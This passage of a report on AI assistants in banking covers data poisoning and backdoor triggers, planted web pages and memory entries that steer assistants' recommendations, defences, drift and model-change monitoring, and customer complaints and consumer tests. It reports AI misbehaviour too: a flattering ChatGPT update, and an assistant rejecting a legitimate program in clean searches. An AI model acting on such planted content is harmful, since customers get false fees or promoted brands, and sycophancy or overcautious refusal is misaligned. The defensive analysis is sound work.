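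These experiments used artificial data and language models with only 4 or 8 billion parameters. Even so, they show that a bank could buy a set of sample conversations, train a test model on them alone, find nothing wrong and still end up with a backdoor in its final model. The bank's own clean conversations could supply the contrast that activates the backdoor, so it also has to test the model trained on the full mixture.

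### Planted documents, memories and ratings

An attacker can plant a document for retrieval without changing the model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) explains that such an attack succeeds only if the search finds the document and the model then adopts its false claim. *TRIS* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment, PoisonedRAG, five planted passages per question were enough to produce the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time.

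An assistant that searches the open web can be poisoned by far more people than one limited to a bank's own documents. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 44 requests for product or service recommendations, a quarter of them about finance. They replaced up to three of the top ten search results with invented pages promoting a particular brand. On average, the models recommended that brand in 13.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

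The type of page made a large difference:

| What the invented pages did | Average success |
|---|---|
| Hid an instruction to the model | 0.3% |
| Posed as one official source | 14.2% |
| Posed as three independent sources that agreed | 24.8% |
| Posed as an official source and two pages citing it | 37.2% |

A filter that looks only for hidden instructions would therefore miss the attacks that worked best. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two agreeing sources and 77% with three, but extra copies of a single official-looking page made little difference. Telling models to check and compare their sources helped in all three models where it was tried, though for Gemini 3 Flash it cut the attack success rate only from 31.4% to 24.6%.

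Chen and colleagues assumed that the invented pages would reach the top results, so an attacker who has to compete for a place there would succeed less often. The finance part also contains only 11 requests. Models can also be too suspicious. In a separate test about add-ons for a genuine AI program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the program or its add-ons in eight of ten searches that contained no planted pages.

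Many assistants also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and a false note can affect every later answer. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to write promotional notes into assistants' memories. The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page or in an email. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled message that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. One attempt promoted a financial blog as a source on cryptocurrency. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group. Microsoft counted attempts, and reports only that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

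There is less evidence on false customer ratings. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to create a general backdoor, one that worked for any harmful request. At that rate an attacker would need about 50 of every 1,000 ratings, which one person with many accounts might manage if few customers leave ratings. But the experiment used comparisons like those trainers make, and promoting a single product could take a different number.

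### What each defence misses

A provenance record lists where each document or training example came from, who added it and when. Once a bank finds one planted item, the record helps it find everything else from the same source. The record does not show whether a source was truthful, and a contractor with a good history can still submit false examples.

Signing a source document protects it from changes after approval. The approver uses a secret key to calculate a code from the file, and any later change to the file makes the code invalid. This would stop an intruder from editing a fee schedule unnoticed, but it would not stop an authorised employee from signing a false one. Last year's schedule also still has a valid signature unless the bank sets an expiry date.

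Outlier tests flag material that looks different from the rest. They could catch documents full of gibberish, but probably not number lists that look just like clean ones, or a retrieved fee schedule that differs from the real one by a single digit. Repetition is sometimes a better clue. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) examines reviews that repeat praise without product facts and can distort an AI system's rankings. Its defence merges repeated claims to limit their influence, though a false claim that appears only once would remain.

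In a held-out trigger test, the bank keeps a secret list of possible triggers, such as names, product codes and odd phrases, and adds them to test questions. An answer that changes for no good reason is a warning sign of a backdoor. The list can cover only a tiny share of possible triggers, and a phrase similar to the real trigger may not reveal the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to their triggers, the backdoors mostly stayed hidden. Clarke and colleagues, however, drew out part of the misaligned behaviour with an instruction that resembled their trigger.

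A bank can also remove possible triggers before training. Deleting the names from the number lists eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. Deleting customers' names from training conversations would also protect privacy, but an attacker could use a product or a turn of phrase as the trigger instead.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the model, documents or memory. It is quick if the bank has kept the old versions and knows when the poisoning began. Otherwise the bank may restore a version that already contains the planted material. Rolling back the whole document store would also bring back outdated fee information.

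### Measuring a change in the questions

Ordinary drift happens when customers start to ask about different things, the bank introduces a new rate or fee that changes the right answers, or a provider changes the model.

The population stability index, which lenders have long used to check credit scores, measures the first of these changes. The bank sorts questions into groups, called bins, and compares each group's share in an old and a new period:

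index = sum over bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Suppose half of all questions used to be about cards, 30% about mortgages and 20% about fraud, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%:

| Subject | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln 0.70 = 0.0535 |
| Mortgages | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Fraud | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln 1.75 = 0.0839 |
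| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1374, or about 0.14 |

A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a large one. The effect on customers can be larger or smaller than the index suggests. If the assistant is wrong on 1% of card questions, 2% of mortgage questions and 6% of fraud questions, a change in the mix of questions can raise its overall error rate from 2.3% to about 3.1%, even though the model is no worse at any subject.

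The rule of thumb also does not account for the number of questions. The index between two random samples of 50 questions each, drawn from an unchanged mix of three subjects, averages about 0.08 by chance. With 5,000 questions in each sample, the average is below 0.001.

The index can't detect a change in the correct answers. If the bank cuts its early-repayment fee from 2% to 1% and the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, every term in the index is zero, but an assistant that still answers "2%" is now wrong about every loan with that fee. The index also misses any change within a bin, such as when mortgage customers stop asking about moving house and start asking how to avoid losing their home.

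Comparing text embeddings, the lists of numbers that RAG systems use for search, can reveal a change within a bin. The bank can average the embeddings of this month's mortgage questions and measure the distance from last month's average. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so training a program to tell the two months' questions apart is more sensitive. If its AUROC on new examples is close to 0.5, it has found no difference. Neither method detects the fee change if customers ask about it in the same words. Comparing the answers may not help much either, because only one number in them should have changed.

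*GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system and defines drift more narrowly, as questions outside the intended subject. The system first uses a questionnaire to identify the risks of a planned use, and a person reviews them. Once the service is running, one program looks for risky messages and answers, another looks for off-topic questions, and a third reports incidents. The best drift detector, an LLM judge that scores each question's relevance, was right 86% of the time. A detector that used fixed examples was right 66% of the time, and a model without examples accepted every question as relevant.

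The test used artificial questions about software development, so the 86% doesn't transfer to a bank. A system that detects off-topic questions would also miss the new fee and the shift from cards to fraud, because cards and fraud are both proper subjects for the assistant.

### Fixed questions and sequential alarms

A bank can detect wrong fees in the assistant's answers by asking it a fixed set of questions with known answers every day and counting the errors. Whoever changes a fee must also update the expected answer, or the test will accept the old fee and count the new one as an error.

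If a daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 79%. A stricter daily limit would reduce false alarms but could miss a small, lasting increase in errors.

Sequential alarms handle this by adding up evidence over time. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose the assistant normally gets 10 of 200 test questions wrong. Each day the bank updates a running total:

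new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's errors − 12).

The method raises an alarm when the running total passes 10. At the normal error rate, the total tends to fall back to zero. If errors rise to 15 a day, the total climbs to 3, 6, 9 and then 12, triggering the alarm on the fourth day. A single-day limit of 20 errors would miss this change. The bank has to choose both the number subtracted each day, here 12, and the alarm threshold of 10. Lower values would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

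Sequential methods can be slower than simpler ones. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored single answers as a model wrote them, a fixed threshold flagged wrong solutions to mathematics problems earlier than two sequential tests that were more complex.

Fixed questions detect ordinary drift much better than they detect backdoors. A poisoned model can answer all 200 questions correctly every day if none of them contains the trigger.

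### When a provider changes the model

A bank that uses a model over the internet may not know when the model changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, new hidden instructions and compression of the model's parameters. Providers publish release notes but rarely describe changes in behaviour in a form that software can check, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

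Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 model services from ten providers, asked for a single token, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely replies. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model has not changed, partly because a provider's computers process many customers' requests together. So they compared averages over consecutive blocks of 24 readings and flagged a change only when the difference was far outside the usual range for that service.

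The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months. The rate varied a lot between providers, with nine changes across the 14 services from Fireworks and none across the 19 from OpenAI. In tests on models the researchers had altered themselves, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating a set of 100 benchmark questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks with the method would cost about $0.14, compared with $332 for the benchmark.

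No provider confirmed the 37 suspected changes. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it doesn't show whether the answers got worse. It also requires token probabilities, which were available from 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a company that gives access to many providers' models.

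A change in the probabilities is therefore a reason to run the full set of banking questions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends choosing a fixed model version where the provider offers one. A fixed version lets the bank choose when to upgrade, but the bank should keep testing it because the provider may still change the hardware or software that runs it.

### Answers that vary when nothing has changed

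To recognise drift, a bank first needs to know how much answers vary normally. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured this for financial work. Five models answered questions about banks' annual reports, wrote summaries for clients and turned questions into database queries. The researchers repeated each task 16 times per setting, for a total of 480 runs. With deliberate randomness turned off, these shares of the outputs were identical:

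| Model | Annual reports | Summaries | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Despite its title, the study measured differences between repeated runs and did not follow any model over time. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for regulated tasks and that larger ones are unsuitable. One 120-billion-parameter model, run 16 times per setting on one company's service, is too little evidence for that conclusion. Both work for IBM, which makes one of the two models they recommend. A model can also repeat the same wrong answer, as Wang found with Qwen3-8B, and customers need the correct fee more than they need consistent wording.

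Other evidence suggests that the variation comes largely from how a provider runs the model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites one experiment in which more than 98% of tokens matched when a model repeated an answer with fixed settings, and another in which answers repeated exactly on fixed hardware. The 98% figure is consistent with the IBM study, because two answers can match on 98 of 100 tokens and still fail a test for identical text.

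Two follow-up studies examined agents, which look things up and take actions before reaching a decision. Both are by one of the same IBM researchers, so they are not independent confirmation. The first, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), analysed 2,957 runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. On the data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision every time in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

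The second, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), tested newer models in July 2026, running each case three times. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions agreed 95.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5's 94.2%. When the comparison also included every tool call, with its inputs and results, agreement fell to 51.5% and 45.0%. Some differences, such as the order of lookups, are harmless, but others change the evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for earlier fixes using slightly different terms across the three runs. One search found nothing and the other two found a record of 50 similar cases, but all three runs ended in the same decision.

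A bank that compares only final decisions could therefore miss a change in how the assistant reaches them. It needs several runs of each test case from before an update to tell whether the variation afterwards is unusual. It must also use the same number of runs before and after, because a larger set of runs is less likely to agree completely. If a model gives its usual decision 90% of the time and one alternative otherwise, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight will all agree only 43%.

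### Telling an attack from ordinary change

Errors with different causes can look the same on a chart of daily errors. If an assistant begins to tell customers that early repayment is free, someone may have planted a false document, or an employee may have uploaded the policy for a different product. The provider may have changed the model, or the bank may have ended a fee waiver without updating its documents. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of three occasions in 2025 when altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok. The company blamed two on employees acting without permission and the third on a faulty update.

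An investigator should save the current model version, documents, memory and logs before anyone fixes the problem, because the fix can destroy evidence. The investigator should then confirm what the right answer was on the relevant date. If a fee changed and the assistant's answer did not, the simplest explanation is that someone missed an update.

If that doesn't explain the error, the investigator can replay the question with old and new components. Khatchadourian recommends changing one component at a time and keeping the rest fixed, including what the tools return. The results might look like this:

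| | Documents from last month | Current documents |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's model | Right fee | Wrong fee |
| Current model | Right fee | Wrong fee |

Here both models give wrong answers with the new documents, so the error comes from the documents. If it came from the new model, both answers in the bottom row would be wrong. If only the bottom-right answer were wrong, the new model would be handling the new documents badly. Each replay needs several runs because answers normally vary from run to run. If a bank depends on an outside provider, last month's model may no longer be available. The bank can then test the documents but has to ask the provider about the model.

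This works only if the log is complete. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the records of repeated runs. The records still agreed perfectly with one another, so an investigator who saw only those records could not tell that anything was missing. A second record, made by the program that carries out the calls, revealed every deletion.

Replay can locate the cause of an error but can't show whether it was deliberate. To judge that, the investigator needs to know who added the document, what else that person or account changed, and who gains from the error. A false answer that promotes one company, or several new sources that make the same claim on the same day, would be more suspicious than a general fall in accuracy. But an honest mistake can also affect just one product, so the pattern of errors alone doesn't prove intent.

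Backdoors need a different search because the wrong answers may appear only with a trigger. Investigators can look for a feature that the failed conversations share, such as a name or phrase, then repeat the conversations with only that feature changed, as in a paired audit. If the errors disappear, the feature may be the trigger. To find the source, engineers can retrain the model on all the data except one suspect batch and see whether the behaviour goes away. Training on the suspect batch alone would take less computation, but the German experiment shows that this test could miss poisoned data.

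## What happened in services used by customers

An investigator can replay a failed conversation only after someone has noticed the failure. When a service is open to the public, a customer, a journalist or a lawyer is often the one who notices. Complaints, consumer tests, legal cases and surveys record what these people noticed, and each leaves out different failures.

### Complaints about older chatbots

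The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) is an early official account of the problems customers had with chatbots. By then the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and an estimated 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The CFPB quoted eight customer complaints sent between June 2020 and January 2023. It did not count the complaints about chatbots or compare them with the number of conversations, so the report gives no failure rate.

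One customer used a bank's chat service to dispute a transaction. An agent promised to open a dispute and provide a temporary credit within 48 hours. The following week there was no credit, and online banking showed no dispute. A second agent confirmed that the first had never opened one, made the same promise and could not give a case number. When the customer wrote to the CFPB, a third agent was handling the chat and the money was still missing. A simple check could have caught this by allowing the words "we have opened your dispute" only after the dispute system had returned a case number. It is unclear from the customer's description whether the "agents" were programs or staff, but the check would work for both.

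Another customer had a credit card payment due that day, but the virtual assistant "kept sending me in circles". The customer could not reach anyone who could take the payment, and expected a late fee and a negative mark on their credit record. The CFPB calls such cases "doom loops". The assistant failed to hand the customer over to a person. It may not have said anything false, so a filter for false answers might not have helped. A bank could require a handover after two failed attempts, or after one if a payment is due that day.

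A third customer was trying to refinance a mortgage, but the lender could not get their credit report because it appeared to be frozen. The credit reporting company's chatbot said the report was "unlocked" and "unfrozen". The customer and the lender then spent two weeks trying to reach a person. A claim checker would have passed the chatbot's answer because it matched the company's record, but the customer needed someone to find out whether that record was wrong.

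The CFPB quoted these customers without the companies' replies, so the causes of their problems are unconfirmed. Most of the complaints also concern older technology. At the time, much of the industry used chatbots that chose from preset replies, and only one of the eight complaints came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The CFPB's evidence that language models give wrong answers came from tests of public chatbots, not from customers' conversations with bank chatbots.

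Some of its figures are less reliable than they look. It relies on a 2017 forecast for its claim that chatbots save companies $8 billion a year. The survey it cites, in which 80% of people felt more frustrated after using a chatbot, comes from an article about customer service during the holidays, not about banks.

Customers in California will have a way out of such loops from 1 January 2027. Businesses there must then try to connect them with a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

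### Complaints in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2024, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88% of them. The rest included about 114,100 complaints on credit cards, 104,200 on checking and savings accounts, 102,900 on money transfers and similar services, and 30,400 on mortgages.

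Bad customer service was a common theme in all four of these smaller groups. Customers described long waits, repeated transfers between departments, and wrong or conflicting information. Users of money transfer services struggled to reach live agents. Some mortgage customers had to wait for a payoff amount, which a customer needs to know to repay early.

For these products, the CFPB does not separate complaints about chatbots from complaints about staff. If a chatbot quotes a customer the wrong fee, the customer might file the complaint under "Trouble during payment process", the most common mortgage category. The figures therefore can't show whether language models have made wrong answers more or less common.

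The overall increase is not enough to answer this question either. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud, and a single credit bureau returned more than 90% of these. Complaints about bank accounts and transfers also rose sharply in early 2025, after the CFPB announced several enforcement cases. The publicity may have led more people to complain even if their service had not changed.

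The companies' replies are also a poor guide to how many complaints were justified. Mortgage companies closed 91% of complaints with only an explanation and 2% with a payment. When customers complained about service on their bank accounts, companies typically replied that they had found no errors and had processed the transactions as requested. Such a reply could be true even if an assistant had told the customer the wrong fee. If the customer then asked to pay off a mortgage because of that answer, the bank's records would show a payment correctly processed at the customer's request.

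Complaint counts for 2026 may not be comparable with earlier ones because the CFPB has changed its complaint portal. The CFPB says the changes will help consumers and protect the system from misuse. Critics quoted by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) argue that the extra steps deter genuine complaints. A fall in complaints in 2026 may therefore not mean that consumers had fewer problems.

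### Money questions put to public assistants

Consumer groups can test public assistants without waiting for complaints. In September 2025 Which?, a UK consumer organisation, put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools. It used a UK internet address and a clean browser each time. Experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included warning people to seek professional advice where necessary.

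In 2026 Which? ran a second test with 15 questions, all about money, on the free versions of five tools. It marked each answer out of 20 on each of five qualities, including accuracy.

| Tool | Overall score, 40 mixed questions (2025) | Overall score, 15 money questions (2026) | Accuracy score, money questions (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
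| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | – | – |

An answer with one mistake could still earn most of the marks, so an accuracy score of 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. Which? did not publish the share of answers that contained an error.

The rankings are also unreliable. Perplexity came first in 2025 and tied for last in 2026, though the questions, the marking and probably the models had changed. Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample. This is a fair criticism of the ranking, since a 45-point difference on one question would account for the three-point lead of Google's tool over ChatGPT. It is a weaker response to the individual errors that Which? found.

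ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist. It also referred people looking for a lost pension to a service that had closed. Copilot and Google AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. When a question about travel insurance did not name the country, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave information irrelevant to a UK customer. Some tools relied on Reddit, YouTube or Instagram, where anyone can post.

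A bank's assistant could avoid many of these errors by using only current documents for the right country. One of the 2025 questions, however, contained a false assumption. Which? asked, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The annual limit for ISAs, which are tax-free accounts, was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to exceed the limit. A claim checker might miss it too if it checked only the claims in the answer and not the assumptions in the question.

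The tools did better on simple questions, such as how to pay off debt. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, all five tools asked about income before answering, and three also asked about the deposit. All five scored higher for clarity than for accuracy on the money questions, so a clear answer was not necessarily correct.

These were tests of free public tools, and OpenAI reported different results when it repeated the questions with ChatGPT's search function switched on. OpenAI named GPT-5.5 among its latest models in its reply, so the tests predate GPT-6 Astra. The scores also don't apply to a bank's own assistant. Outside testers can't easily check answers that depend on a customer's contract, which may be why tests of public tools are easier to find.

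*Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study that tested whether chatbots' advice changed with a customer's race and sex. The researchers put three invented situations to seven public chatbots and changed only those two details. One customer was a 30-year-old earning $100,000 who wanted to know how much to keep in an emergency fund. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek recommended larger funds for women and African Americans than for men and white people. Claude recommended $37,500, about four and a half months' income, in every case. Meta AI steered women towards investments with fewer stocks.

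All seven chatbots gave every retiree the standard advice to withdraw 4% of their savings a year. The researchers considered the chatbots' advice sound overall, but customers who follow it could still end up with different amounts of savings for no good reason. Peat doesn't report how many times the researchers repeated each question. Without repeats, some of these differences could be due to chance.

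### Three failures outside banking

Some of the best-documented failures happened to other kinds of company, but a bank could make the same mistakes.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt to buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). Comparing the chatbot's answer with the airline's written policy would have caught the error.

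*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is not a finance case, and a Canadian provincial tribunal does not bind courts in the United States or Britain. But the same argument would be just as awkward for a bank whose assistant had promised to refund a prepayment fee. The case also shows how much a customer may have to do to recover a loss. Moffatt bought the ticket, claimed the discount, was refused and then had to bring a case. A customer owed $50 might give up after the refusal.

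In another case, Ticketmaster UK had put a chatbot from a supplier, Inbenta, on its payment page. In 2018 hackers broke into Inbenta's servers and added code that recorded what customers typed when they paid. According to the CFPB's 2023 report, the attack affected 9.4 million people and exposed the details of 60,000 payment cards. Filtering the chatbot's answers could not have prevented this, but keeping the supplier's code off the payment page would have protected the card details customers typed there.

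The third failure affected a public assistant with many users. *AI in Consumer Finance*, an April 2026 analysis by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, describes how OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in spring 2025 and restored the earlier version because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable". Checks before release had failed to stop the update. Consumer Reports warns that a flattering assistant could encourage risky financial decisions, but gives no example of a customer who lost money this way. Still, a single update can make an assistant less reliable, including for people who ask it about money.

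When a public assistant gives bad financial advice, the user usually bears the loss. Google and Microsoft responded to the 2026 test by advising people to check the answers or consult a professional. Which? notes that consumers cannot yet get compensation from AI companies for inaccurate advice, although a review commissioned by the UK's financial regulator considered the idea.

### When a customer's own agent makes a mistake

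It is less clear who should pay when another company's AI agent makes a mistake while using a customer's bank account. In October, *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) reported that large US banks had restricted such agents because they feared unauthorised transactions. A month later, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the three banks had told customers they might have to pay for an agent's mistakes.

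California is examining whether this unfairly shifts losses onto customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the issue to test existing consumer protection law. These four articles are about feared losses and contract terms, so they are not evidence that agents often send money to the wrong place.

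The 2025 complaints suggest how a dispute over an agent's mistaken payment might go. When customers reported fraudulent transfers, banks often refused to refund them. The banks argued that the customer had authorised the payment, because whoever made it had the right PIN or confirmation code, or because the customer had taken part in it. If a customer told an agent to pay a $150 electricity bill and it paid $1,500 using the correct login, the bank's records would look much the same as if the customer had made the mistake.

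Settling such a dispute fairly would require records of both the customer's instruction and the agent's action, but the bank would have only a record of the action. A confirmation screen showing the payee and amount would help only if the customer saw it, because an agent that can click "Approve" could confirm its own mistake.

### Customers' experience and trust

Surveys also reach people who never complained. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) covers a nationally representative sample of 4,073 US adults, questioned in September and October 2025. They were asked where they had knowingly encountered AI when dealing with a financial company, and how they felt about it. These are some of the results:

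| Situation | Had encountered AI | Felt positive | Felt negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service chatbot | 46% | 36% | 42% |
| Fraud alert | 22% | 70% | 12% |
| Automated credit decision | 16% | 37% | 34% |
| Personalised loan offer | 15% | 33% | 32% |
| Investment advice | 7% | 40% | 25% |

The columns for positive and negative feelings include only people who had encountered AI in that situation. The remainder had no opinion.

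Fraud alerts have an advantage in this comparison. Customers who receive alerts see both the fraud that the system caught and its false alarms, but a missed fraud produces no alert and so is unlikely to lower the rating. Chatbot customers notice when they can't get help, but they may be happy with a false answer. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how the services felt to use than of how often they were right.

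In its April 2026 analysis, Consumer Reports concludes that trust falls when AI seems to serve a company's efficiency instead of protecting the customer. The survey results are consistent with this conclusion, but the survey did not test it. Consumer Reports also describes a sharp drop in positive feeling for automated credit decisions. Far fewer people felt positive about these decisions than about fraud alerts, but slightly more felt positive about them than negative.

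Consumer Reports also argues that the market rewards companies for adopting AI quickly, whether or not customers benefit. Cloud providers earn more when banks use more computing power, and executives win credit for introducing AI. This is a plausible reason for firms to launch assistants before testing them properly, but Consumer Reports doesn't measure how often that happens. Firms also have reasons to avoid errors, including the cost of refunds and lost customers. Consumer Reports has its own interest in the issue, because it plans to develop a standard for evaluating AI in finance.

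The wording of a question can change how worried people seem. When the survey asked directly about unfair treatment, 75% of people were at least somewhat concerned. But when they could choose up to three of the biggest risks from a list, only 16% chose increased bias, while 45% chose errors. Many people may worry about bias but worry more about other risks.

People were wary of letting AI take actions. Only 35% would be comfortable with a chatbot that could access their account and fix a billing problem. If an AI system's mistake affected them, 48% would want a person to review the decision and 40% would want compensation. Most respondents (58%) thought financial companies should continuously monitor their AI systems for fairness and accuracy.

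Commonwealth, a US organisation that studies financial services, found that 76% of respondents had used their bank's chatbot at least once. This is higher than Consumer Reports' 46%, probably in part because some people use a chatbot without thinking of it as AI. Commonwealth attributes limited trust in such services mainly to older chatbots that couldn't give personalised help, and expects generative AI to do better. Its report, *Earning Trust with Every Interaction* (2025), draws on a 2024 national survey and two field tests with credit union members.

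A TD Bank survey found that 62% of Americans trusted AI to provide honest and reliable information, but only 18% would trust it to make financial recommendations on its own. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* quotes a speaker on the results who describes people's greater trust in banks as an advantage that banks need to maintain. TD benefits from this conclusion, though Consumer Reports also found that people wanted human review.

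People use AI for financial advice despite distrust of it. In Which?'s 2025 survey of 4,189 UK adults, 17% said they relied on AI for financial advice. A bank that offers no AI adviser may still have customers who make decisions using a public assistant, even if Consumer Reports is right that customers didn't ask their banks for AI advisers.

### Results that firms publish

Banks and their suppliers have the best data on their own services, but they choose which results to publish. Ryt Bank reported its own hallucination rate. The report that FinRAG-12B resolved more questions at a US credit union came mostly from employees of the company that sells it. These results may still be accurate, but outsiders can't tell whether less successful services went unreported.

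Some published figures measure only how much people use a service. By October 2022, for example, nearly 32 million customers had used Bank of America's assistant, Erica, in more than a billion interactions. These figures show that Erica was popular, but a customer who had to ask the same question five times would add more interactions than one who got the right answer immediately.

The share of questions resolved without a human agent is a similarly weak measure, because a customer who gives up and closes the chat may look the same in the log as one who got the right answer. The older chatbots in the CFPB's complaints could have scored well on it by making staff hard to reach.

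A bank could learn much more by checking a random sample of resolved conversations against customers' contracts. At the credit union, FinRAG-12B resolved about 1,900 questions without human help. If experts had checked a random 200 of these and found no false answers, the error rate among resolved questions would probably have been below 1.5%. An outside reviewer with no stake in the result could do the same check if the bank gave them access to the conversations and the customers' records.

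### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and 100 are wrong. If one customer in ten notices the error, and one in five of those complains to the bank, the bank receives two complaints a month. If one in ten of the customers who complain then goes to the regulator, the regulator receives one complaint every five months on average.

With these invented rates, the regulator would hear nothing in about 82% of months, compared with about 96% if the assistant made only 20 errors a month. A quiet month is therefore almost as likely with the worse assistant as with the better one. Several quiet years would be stronger evidence, but only if customers could recognise the errors and complain about them.

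Customers are also more likely to notice some errors than others. If the mortgage assistant quotes a fee of $1,000 when the right one is $2,000, the customer will see the difference on the bill. If it quotes $4,000, the customer may decide not to repay early or refinance, and so never receive a bill that reveals the mistake. They may then go on paying a higher interest rate for years. Complaints would therefore over-represent fees that were quoted too low. Unequal treatment is even harder to notice, because customers see only their own answers.

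Firms can also keep failures private. A bank that discovers a wrong answer can refund the fee, correct the document and tell only the customer. This may be good for the customer, but other banks can't learn from the mistake. Public cases are therefore more likely to involve a customer who persisted, as Moffatt did, or a failure too large to hide.

Test customers could avoid these problems. A consumer group or regulator could open real accounts, ask the assistant about fees that the testers already know, and count the wrong answers. It could also use these accounts for paired audits. Testing answers about loan repayment costs would be expensive, because a tester would first have to take out a loan such as a mortgage, but a bank could provide realistic test accounts on its live system. The testers would then have to choose the questions themselves, without telling the bank in advance.

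## Rules, examinations and what banks report doing

Most recent guidance on AI in banking deals with internal arrangements, such as who at the bank runs an assistant, who approved it for fee questions and who can turn it off. A regulator would want to know these things after an assistant quoted its test customers a wrong fee. The duty to give customers true answers comes from older laws, which apply whether a person or a program writes the answer.

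### Running an assistant inside a bank

The bank first has to name an owner, the manager who is responsible for what the assistant does. For the mortgage assistant, the head of mortgage servicing is a better choice than the head of technology, because the head of servicing will know when a fee is about to change. The bank then adds the assistant to an inventory of all its AI systems. If a supplier reports a flaw in a model, staff can use the inventory to find every service that depends on that model.

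An invented bank's entry for the mortgage assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of mortgage servicing |
| Permitted uses | Explain fees and payoff steps to existing mortgage customers |
| Prohibited uses | Approve or refuse a loan, change an account |
| Data it may read | The signed-in customer's loan record, the current fee schedule |
| Model | Supplier, version and date of last change |
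| Error limits | Review if more than 1% of a weekly sample of 200 answers are wrong, stop if more than 3% are |
| Escalation | Disputes and signs of hardship go to a person the same day |
| Who can stop it | The owner, or the operations manager on duty |
| Fallback | Telephone staff and a fixed page of fees |
| Independent review | Before launch, after each change of model, and once a year |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of US guidance, includes similar contents. It also lists who or what may call on the system, which matters when one AI agent can give work to another.

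If the assistant's true error rate is exactly 1%, about a third of weekly samples will by chance contain three or more wrong answers and trigger a review. Fewer than one sample in 200 will contain the seven needed for a stop. If the true rate rises to 5%, a sample has about an 88% chance of triggering the stop. A new error can still go unnoticed for days between weekly samples, so the bank also needs the daily test questions that detect drift.

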